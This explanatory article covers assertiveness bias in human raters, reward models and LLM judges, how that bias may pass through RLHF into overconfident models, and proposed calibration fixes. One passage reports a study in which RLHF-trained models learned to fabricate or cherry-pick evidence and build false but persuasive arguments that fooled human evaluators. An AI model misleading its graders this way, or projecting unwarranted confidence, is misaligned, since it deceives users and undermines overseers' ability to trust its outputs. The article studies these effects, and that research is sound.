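# Assertiveness bias shared by human annotators and language-model judges

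## How answers are graded and what assertiveness means

Assertiveness bias is the tendency of a grader, whether a person or a language model, to rate an answer as more correct or better because it is worded confidently. AI developers use both kinds of grader to compare chatbots and train new ones, so the bias can raise a false answer's score and teach a chatbot to sound more certain than it should. Researchers have reported the bias in both people and models, but they disagree about how large it is in capable models and whether models learned it from people.

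Take the question "What is the capital of Tanzania?" The correct answer is Dodoma. Suppose a chatbot names Dar es Salaam instead, and words the mistake in one of three ways:

- "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Dar es Salaam."
- "It's Dar es Salaam."
- "I'm 100% certain it's Dar es Salaam."

A grader judging whether the answer is correct should give all three versions the same grade, since they all name the wrong city. A grader judging usefulness could fairly mark the hedged version up, because it warns the reader to check, and mark the emphatic version down. The grader has no reason on either task to grade the emphatic version above the hedged one, but assertiveness bias pushes grades in that direction.

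### How people grade

Human graders mostly produce either preference labels or error labels. A preference label records which answer is better, or how good one answer is overall. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 preference labels. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justified their ratings in a sentence or two. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed work experience in software. The guidelines encouraged annotators to check facts on the web and forbade them to use language models.

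The team then kept the three votes that agreed most and averaged them. This removes careless votes, but it can also remove careful ones. If one of five annotators looks up a confident claim and finds it false, while the other four accept it, the filter drops the correct vote. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and credit part of it to this filtering, so the agreement cannot show that the annotators caught the errors.

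A preference label is also relative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that the chosen answer is often not correct. It only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong.

An error label is narrower than a preference score because it records only whether an answer contains a particular kind of mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected both for the same texts. One group of paid online workers answered yes or no for each of ten error types, including factual error, repetition and refusal to answer. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did, so a high preference score is weak evidence that an answer is true.

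### How preference labels train a model

Developers also use preference labels to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert outlines it, they start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

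The standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of beating the other, and a lead of two points raises the chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the labelled pairs. Developers usually discard the strength of each preference and keep only which answer was preferred.

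The formula does not include the reason annotators chose an answer. If they pick the more confident answer more often than its accuracy warrants, a reward model can fit their labels better by scoring confident wording higher, and training then rewards the language model for producing such wording.

### How models grade

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. Model judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human annotators. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's label costs under a cent. In some newer training pipelines, a judge also scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and that score is used directly as the reward.

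Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, sort judges into discriminative ones, which map a question and an answer straight to a number, and generative ones, which write out a verdict. Reward models are discriminative. A developer can make a generative judge by prompting a general-purpose model with grading instructions or by fine-tuning a model to grade. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) lists the usual fine-tuning methods: imitating good judgments, training on pairs of good and bad judgments, and reinforcement learning that rewards the judge when its verdict matches a known answer.

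The developer must decide what to show the judge, whether it is a person or a model. In pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for a single score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. A confident tone could raise that score by making the answer seem clearer, and the score wouldn't show how the judge rated its accuracy. In pairwise grading, the format developers use most, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one.

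*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring each answer separately (pointwise). The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

Either format can be reference-guided, meaning that the developer gives the judge the correct answer along with the answer to be graded. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, grade answers to ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. It passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, in 6 of 20 with step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. Without a reference, a judge can be misled by the answers it is grading even when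 it could solve the problem on its own, as happened with GPT-4 in at least one of these failures.

### The vocabulary of confidence

Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are true. It depends partly on epistemic markers, phrases that signal how sure the speaker is. Linguists distinguish strengtheners, which express certainty ("I'm 100% certain"), from weakeners, which express doubt ("I'm not sure, but maybe"). An answer with a weakener is hedged, and one with no marker is a plain statement.

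Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, catalogued 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners in the output of nine models, then tested how people respond to them. They showed 25 participants hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and had them choose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it began with a strengthener or a plain statement, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it began with a weakener.

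So a plain statement is neutral only in form. The sample was small and American, but the result suggests that readers would see a large difference between the hedged and plain versions of the three Tanzanian answers, and almost none between the plain and emphatic versions.

Markers are also only part of assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues varied the whole tone of an answer by giving the model a hidden instruction, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Tone of this kind is closer to what users meet in practice, but it is harder to study because the instruction also changes the content. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, whereas adding a marker to a finished sentence leaves its claim unchanged. Two experiments on "assertiveness" may therefore have changed quite different things.

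### Three effects under one name

A grader can miss an error because the text sounds sure. For example, the grader may mark Dar es Salaam as wrong when the answer is hedged but accept it when the answer is emphatic. Hosking and colleagues found this pattern in online workers. Measuring this failure of detection requires error labels from the graders and a reliable record of which answers are wrong.

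A grader can also prefer the more assertive of two answers without having missed an error. The grader may choose by tone because both answers are right, because both are wrong, or because they haven't checked. This shows up only in preference labels, and the label alone isn't enough to distinguish it from a missed error.

Finally, a grader can mark down a hedged answer while giving emphatic wording no bonus over plain wording. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this in several public datasets of preference labels. Weakeners were more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%), and strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts too (2.95% against 2.72%). They concluded that the annotators were biased against doubt but not in favour of certainty. To tell these two biases apart, a study needs a plain version of the answer as well as hedged and emphatic ones.

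A judge that penalizes hedging can appear better at detecting wrong answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test set in which judges grade the same answers with strengtheners, with weakeners and with neither. In its question-answering part, the judge also has a reference answer. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they were hedged. It rejected 46.8% of incorrect answers from the same source when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. Hedging made the model more likely to reject both correct and incorrect answers, so it would have seemed to improve on a test containing only incorrect ones. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate for the correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%.

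### Bias and error

Not every wrong verdict on a confident answer is a biased one. Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw the line formally. Let Q be the quality of each answer at the task, Z its attributes that are irrelevant to the task (tone, length, formatting), and C the context in which the judge sees the answers. A sound verdict depends on quality alone:

verdict = f(Q).

Real verdicts may depend on more:

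verdict = f(Q, Z, C).

Judgment bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C varies and Q stays fixed. Judgment error is a wrong estimate of Q caused by a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. A judge that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" because it cannot do the arithmetic has made an error. A judge shows bias if it rejects that sentence but accepts it with "undoubtedly" in front. When a judge misses a mistake in a confident text, the cause can be either, and changing the wording and grading the text again can show which.

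Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, does this on a large scale. It takes pairs of answers, rewrites the better one to sound less sure and the worse one to sound surer, and measures the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. Accuracy is a poor guide to that share. Two reward models of the same size scored 86.0% and 84.1% on the unaltered pairs in the assertiveness set, but after the rewriting, the first lost 6.3% of its correct verdicts and the second lost 20.7%. The rewriting changes both answers, so a verdict may become wrong because the judge favors the surer answer, penalizes the less sure one, or no longer detects an error.

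The definition depends on Q staying fixed, which is hard to establish for two reasons. First, what counts as quality depends on the task. Tone is irrelevant to an error label, but for a preference label a well-placed hedge is arguably part of a good answer. Second, someone must decide which answer was better to begin with. JudgeBiasBench takes its pairs and their correct verdicts from the HelpSteer3 preference labels. It then uses another model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard pairs in which the rewriting may have changed which answer was better, leaving 351 of 500 assertiveness pairs. If the original annotators preferred a false answer because it sounded confident, the benchmark would count their choice as correct.

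Tests of judges generally also depend on human labels. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy in the usual way, as the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as human annotators. Zheng and colleagues recommended GPT-4 as a judge because it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, which would make them a reasonable standard.

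A language-model judge's agreement with humans depends a good deal on which humans supply the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

Developers usually validate a model judge by how well it agrees with people. If those people also favour confident wording, the judge can pass the test because of its bias.

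## Human raters who miss errors in assertive answers

The main evidence that people overlook errors in confident text comes from two experiments that Hosking and colleagues published in 2023. The first measured which kinds of error lower an answer's overall score. The second varied the tone of the answers and measured how often raters reported errors in them. The answers came from models of that time. Hosking and colleagues checked for errors themselves and found a factual error in about one in five answers written without any instruction about tone.

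### Which errors lower an answer's score

The prompts came from three datasets and asked for a summary of a news article, a product description based on an Amazon listing, or instructions from the how-to site WikiHow. In the first experiment, four models answered them: Falcon 40B, MPT 30B, and a small and a large version of Command, a commercial model from Cohere, where two of the three authors worked. The team added a human-written text for each prompt, for a total of 900 texts.

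The raters were native English speakers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid online studies. They saw two texts at a time, and four people rated each text. One group reported errors and another gave overall scores, so the team used a regression to connect the two. It chose a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from the errors and sets the weight of uninformative errors to zero:

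predicted score = baseline − sum of the weights of the errors present.

Hosking and colleagues found that a factual error lowered the predicted score by 0.35 on the five-point scale, and misstating something in the request lowered it by 0.21. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score by well over twice as much as a factual error.

The people giving overall scores may have put little weight on factual errors because they noticed them and didn't mind much, or because they never noticed them. Another comparison suggests they missed at least some. The raters who checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end of their form, and their scores tracked almost every type of error more closely than those of people who had not seen the list. The team calls this a priming effect, meaning that asking people to look for errors makes them give those errors more weight. But some of the difference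 would appear without any priming, because the error-checkers' scores were compared with their own error reports, while the other raters' scores were compared with reports by strangers.

As an attention check, the team also inserted off-topic texts, which were a model's answers to different prompts and so could be accurate but useless. Raters scored these below the on-topic texts more than 97% of the time, which shows they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in the off-topic texts, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The team suspects that raters form a quick impression of the whole text, and that a bad impression makes them more likely to report particular errors.

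### Changing the tone

If a bad impression makes raters report more errors, a confident tone might make them report fewer. To test this, the team generated 1,500 new texts, with Llama 2 13B Chat in place of the human writers. Each model answered either normally or under a hidden instruction to be assertive, to be cautious (as if it did not know the topic), to use simple language (as if for a child), or to use complex language full of technical terms.

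Separate groups of raters judged overall quality, errors, and how assertive and complex each text was. The authors then checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error, to estimate how many errors there really were. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer:

| Instruction to the model | Error rate, paid raters | Error rate, authors | Raters' rate as a share of authors' |
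|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The paid raters reported the most errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive ones, whereas the authors found the fewest in the cautious texts and nearly the most in the assertive ones. The paid raters' rate for misstatements of the request also fell, from 8.5% in cautious texts to 2.6% in assertive ones, while the authors' rate rose from 14.6% to 19.3%. Complexity made no significant difference to how many factual errors the paid raters reported.

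Raters also missed repetition in assertive texts, reporting it in 1.2% of them, while the authors found it in 10.5%. A reader can spot repetition without looking anything up, so reluctance to check facts can't fully explain the missed errors.

### How many errors the raters caught

The last column of the table looks like the share of true errors that the raters caught, but it is only an upper bound on that share. Some of the raters' reports are hits, where the text really contains an error, and others are false alarms. The column therefore shows

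(hits + false alarms) / true errors,

which can't be smaller than hits / true errors. If the raters raised no false alarms, they caught 9% of the factual errors in assertive texts. If they raised any, they caught fewer.

Even this bound holds only if the authors' labels were right and both error rates describe the same set of texts. But the authors' percentages match small samples (6 errors in 48 cautious texts, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones), while the paid raters' percentages must cover a larger set. Two more errors in the cautious sample would have cut the ratio for cautious texts from 57% to 43%, and the difference between the authors' error rates for cautious and assertive texts could be due to chance.

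Pooling the raters' answers also exaggerates the effect of tone. In the first experiment, the team recorded an error if most of a text's four raters reported it, and counted an even split as half an error. The second experiment used a similar set-up. Suppose each rater independently catches 30% of errors and raises no false alarms. The pooled rate is then

P(3 or 4 raters catch it) + ½ × P(exactly 2 catch it) ≈ 0.08 + 0.13 ≈ 22%,

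which is about the ratio for ordinary texts. On the same assumptions, the ratios of 57% and 9% correspond to individual raters who catch about 55% and 18% of errors. So a sixfold difference between the panels could come from a threefold difference between individuals.

A confident tone might make raters miss errors in two ways. It might make accurate texts harder to tell from inaccurate ones, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or it might make raters less willing to report errors of any kind, so that they catch fewer real errors and also raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this a change of threshold. Raters miss confident errors in both cases, but if the threshold changes, they also wrongly mark down accurate answers more often when those answers sound cautious.

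The table can't separate the two, but the individual ratings might. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo provide them in their public code repository, *human-feedback-paper*. Matching the ratings to the authors' labels for each text would give hits and false alarms directly, though only for a few dozen texts in each tone.

### Other explanations for the gap

The experts in this study were its authors, who knew what they hoped to find. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, says they had "a vested interest in the study" and so took the time to check each text carefully. That is a reason to trust their thoroughness, but they could see each text's tone and may have searched harder in the assertive ones. This would make the 24.6% too high and the 9% too low. It would not explain why the paid raters reported three times as many errors in cautious texts as in assertive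 ones. That difference would be accurate only if the cautious texts contained about three times as many errors, and the authors found half as many in them as in the assertive texts.

Changes in content are harder to rule out. The larger Command model's normal answer to a question about making sloe gin was to prick the sloes and put them in a jar with sugar and spices. Its answer under the assertive instruction was to boil the berries in sugar and water. Its answer under the cautious instruction included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. These answers contain different claims, some easier to check than others.

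Length may also affect how many errors raters report. In the first experiment, raters reported more factual errors in both short and long texts than in medium-length ones. The cautious texts in the second experiment tended to be short, so raters may have reported errors in them for that reason alone.

The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The authors excluded refusals from their main results, but report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. If the models refused the harder prompts, the exclusion could explain why the authors found fewer errors in the cautious texts, but not why the paid raters found more.

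Some of the 7.1% may reflect irrelevance rather than tone, for example in near-refusals such as the answer about ordinary gin. Even with outright refusals removed, the paid raters and the authors each judged 14.6% of the cautious texts to be off topic or padded with irrelevant material, compared with 3.9% and 5.3% of the assertive texts, respectively. The attention check had already shown that raters report extra factual errors in off-topic texts.

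Comparing the assertive texts with the ordinary ones avoids most of these problems, but the evidence is weak. The instruction to be assertive barely changed how assertive the texts seemed to raters, who scored them 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for ordinary texts and 2.83 for cautious ones. Raters reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive texts and 4.3% of the ordinary ones. If the 1,500 texts were split evenly between the instructions, that is about 6 texts compared with about 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The texts in complex language scored slightly higher for assertiveness than the assertive ones, at 3.77, yet raters reported factual errors in 4.4% of them, about the same as in ordinary texts.

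The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that paid raters miss most factual errors, whatever the tone. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of texts and a reported median of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. The evidence that a confident tone makes raters miss more errors is suggestive but weaker, and the 9% figure is too uncertain to show how many more.

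### Assertiveness and overall quality

Across the texts in the second experiment, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. According to the paper, it is unclear which way the influence runs. Raters may reward a confident tone, or a complete and well-organised answer may come across as more confident. A third factor could also drive both ratings. For example, a model that knows little about a topic is likely to write a worse and less confident answer.

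The correlation is harder to interpret because the rating form labelled the trait "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was. A good answer persuades partly by being good, so these ratings should correlate somewhat with quality even if raters don't care about tone. The same problem affects the study's finding that raters report fewer errors in texts that other people rate as more assertive. An obvious mistake makes an answer less persuasive, so it may lower the assertiveness rating, rather than assertiveness making raters miss the mistake. The comparison between hidden instructions doesn't depend on these ratings, so the form's wording can't explain its result.

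Cautious texts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, against 3.75 for ordinary texts and 3.84 for assertive ones. Raters clearly disliked what the cautious instruction produced, but they showed little sign of rewarding extra confidence. The paper also compares Llama 2 with Command and suggests that training on human preferences may make models more assertive.

### Later tests of error detection

Few researchers have followed this up. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies that examined how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants per study.

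*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of error detection, and it largely avoids changing the content along with the tone. The researchers took 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short description, and had GPT-4V explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some explanations intact and planted an error in the others by removing a needed step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then changed the tone by substituting words such as "perhaps" or "definitely", which altered the average length by only about 1.5 tokens (word fragments). Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

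Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the explanation was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. In a regression that accounted for error type and scenario difficulty, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% relative to neutral wording. The effect was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

The result supports Hosking and colleagues on the direction of the effect but suggests it is smaller. The participants also had more time, a median of 6.8 minutes for a single explanation, and the errors were planted in moral reasoning, where a search engine is little help. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the earlier gap came from changes in content.

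It also doesn't show whether tone affects how well people distinguish flawed explanations from clean ones or how readily they report errors. The three rates average about 46%, which is close to the average for all the explanations (about 48%) and well below the average for the flawed ones (about 58%), so they evidently include the clean explanations. Part of the drop under confident wording may therefore be a drop in false alarms. Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the clean explanations, with the rate at 4% when the model's verdict matched the benchmark's label and 27% when it didn't. This suggests that people who disliked the conclusion were more likely to find fault with the reasoning. Hosking and colleagues' off-topic texts produced a similar effect.

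Tone had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Average trust was 2.56 on a seven-point scale for hedged explanations and 2.70 for both neutral and confident ones. With the content nearly constant, confident wording made errors harder to notice but did not make people like the answer more. This makes it more likely that the cautious texts in the 2023 study received low quality scores mostly because of their content, though trust and quality are different measures.

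*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports a contrary result, but from only nine crowd workers, split into three groups that each saw one kind of wording.

Other studies measure how well people grade answers but don't isolate tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and paid them double for a correct verdict. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, readers accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after it with one reward model, and 46.7% and 70.2% with another. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent but false arguments, which make an answer more convincing in ways that go well beyond a confident tone.

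The training in that study was also unusual. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained saw a version cut so short that 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable, so it could learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right. When they restored the passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

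Chandna and colleagues' criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But they didn't repeat the part of the study with human readers, so their criticism doesn't undo the finding that motivated readers who had the passage in front of them accepted most of the wrong answers from a model trained this way.

People also tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when asked to give it as a probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared participants' estimates of how likely a model's answer was to be correct with how often such answers were correct. When participants saw the model's standard explanations, their estimates were much further from the truth than the model's internal confidence, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. Estimating correctness is closer to grading an answer than to relying on it,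 but the result shows general overconfidence in models rather than a response to any particular wording.

### Studies of reliance

A larger body of evidence concerns reliance, or whether people choose to use an answer, and can easily be mistaken for evidence about grading. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended the reliance experiment of Zhou and colleagues beyond English. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in the original experiment, participants saw only the opening of each reply.

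Participants chose to use replies that opened with a strengthener 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to use replies that opened with a weakener in Japanese than in English. Linguists have found that hedging is more common in Japanese, so a Japanese "I think" may signal less doubt than its English translation. If the same holds for grading, raters working in different languages could respond differently to the same degree of hedging.

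Rathi and colleagues then estimated how often this reliance would lead people astray. They multiplied the reliance rate for strengtheners by the share of a model's strengthened answers that were wrong:

risk = P(person relies | strengthener) × P(answer is wrong | strengthener).

Multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate gives 0.663 × 0.113 ≈ 7.5% for GPT-4o in English and 0.789 × 0.149 ≈ 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the products are 25% and 55%. These are projections of how often people would use wrong answers, not measured rates, because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from a broad multiple-choice test.

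The reliance studies suggest which wordings discourage people from checking an answer, but they don't measure how many errors people miss. Participants never saw the answers, so they had no errors to catch, and relying on a confident reply could be reasonable when most such replies are right. A rater grading a finished answer, however, can check the claim itself. Measuring missed errors therefore requires a study that shows people the whole answer.

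## The case that judges learn the bias from human preferences

The argument that judges inherit the bias from people has four steps: raters favour confident wording more than its accuracy warrants, reward models learn to predict those ratings, language models trained on the rewards write more confidently, and those same language models favour confident wording when developers use them as judges.

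The philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters often pick a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one that hedges, so RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". That goes too far, since Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors do lower the scores people give, though not by much. But the argument needs only a small excess preference for confidence, which training could then enlarge.

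### What annotators chose

Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for such a preference in four public datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Both kinds of marker were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Each pair has one text of each sort, so the percentages for weakeners mean that a text containing one was the chosen text

4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02) ≈ 47%

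of the time. The same sum for strengtheners gives 48%.

Direct comparisons produced similar results. Annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

Even this mild penalty for hedging is hard to attribute to tone. The analysis counted markers without controlling for the quality of the texts, so hedged texts may have lost because they were vaguer or more often wrong. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its name indicates, so some of these "human" preferences may not come from people. Paid raters do report fewer errors in assertive texts, which suggests a real bias, but reward models mostly learn from preference labels rather than error labels.

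### How reward models score confidence

Zhou and colleagues then tested the OpenAssistant reward model. They had it score replies to questions asking for a country's capital, using 30 common openings and 183 question–reply pairs in all. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps mean a plain opening would beat a strengthener 96% of the time and a weakener 99.7% of the time.

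However, the replies were only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. A reward model trained on complete answers may score such fragments erratically and may treat an opening like "I'm not sure" as a refusal. Emphatic openings also scored far below plain ones, which is evidence against a general preference for confidence.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test with complete answers. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" in five reward models, including OpenAssistant's, on questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five models significantly favoured the direct one. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%, so the penalty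 for hedging was sometimes large enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. The test had no emphatic version, so it didn't measure whether the models score emphatic answers above plain ones.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a confidence score to the end of each, such as "Confidence: 9". The score was a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. This let them compare two versions of the same answer that differed only in the score.

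The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. When the researchers attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse answer, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without confidence scores.

This design holds content fixed better than any rewriting can, but the number is an unusual kind of assertiveness. Each question came after an instruction to rate the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", so a reward model could reasonably treat a 9 as a favourable review. When the researchers removed the instruction, the preference for high numbers weakened but remained.

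Leng and colleagues also note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence scores. Models trained on such data can't have copied annotators' preference for "Confidence: 9", so they must have generalised from something else, perhaps confident phrasing in the preference data or the way people use ratings out of ten in ordinary text.

A dislike of hedging and a preference for high confidence may well have different causes. *BiasReducer* (2026), which presents a method for correcting reward models, lists them as two separate biases.

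### How a slight preference could grow

The penalties in the reward models look much too large for the preferences in the data. If a reward model did nothing but fit the 47% figure for weakeners, the Bradley–Terry formula would give hedged texts a penalty of

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12 points.

The OpenAssistant model scored weakeners 5.9 points below plain openings. The fragments may account for much of that gap, but research on other biases suggests that training can enlarge a small skew.

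Length is the best-known case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the original labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for jargon in four reward models trained on one large collection of preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs.

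Five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. So the reward models favored features that people judging the same pairs mostly did not. Confidence was not one of the five, but the result shows that a reward model can have a strong stylistic bias even when its raters do not.

### What training on the rewards does

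Zhou and colleagues asked three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to answer questions and express their certainty: a base model trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and a version that had also gone through RLHF. The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF version did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions.

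This is good evidence that the change came late in training, at least for GPT-3, though the three models may have differed in more than their training stage. The Llama 2 chat versions had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

These models' increased use of strengtheners is also odd, since neither the preference data nor the reward model favoured strengtheners over plain statements. It may have happened because the prompts asked for an expression of certainty. If that ruled out a plain statement, a model would have to choose between a strengthener and a weakener, and a penalty for hedging would be enough to push it towards strengtheners.

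Leng and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment because they varied the reward model. They trained an instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 10.

They also tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before using it. For each pair of answers in the preference data, it teaches the reward model to score the chosen answer higher with high confidence than with low, and the rejected answer higher with low confidence than with high. The training loss is

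−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the function that turns a lead into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It strips the confidence line from the answer, obtains a score r, and compares it with a running average m of recent scores:

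final reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores one point above the average. Full confidence then adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If the answer scores one point below the average, full confidence subtracts a point instead.

The researchers measured calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This error can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. Adding it to the accuracy therefore gives an upper limit on how confident the model was on average. These are the results when the model gave direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

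| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 81.6% |

The comparison between PPO with confidence prompts and PPO-M is the most informative, because the two runs used the same prompts and differed in the reward model. With the uncorrected reward model, the language model became more confident. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its direct answers were right 10.5% of the time, and its stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Its calibration error was 89.5 points, which implies that it rated its confidence ten out of ten on practically every answer. Correcting the reward model reduced the overconfidence on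 both tests, so a reward model's bias toward high confidence passes to the language model trained with it.

The results from ordinary PPO give weaker support. The paper reports that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but Llama3-8B's calibration error on direct answers fell on four of the six test sets. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, while the limit on average confidence rose by only 1.1. The large effect appeared when training rewarded the model for stating a number.

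The corrections had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, ordinary PPO got 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The adapted method cut the calibration error of a version of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 17.7 points to 5.1 on CommonsenseQA.

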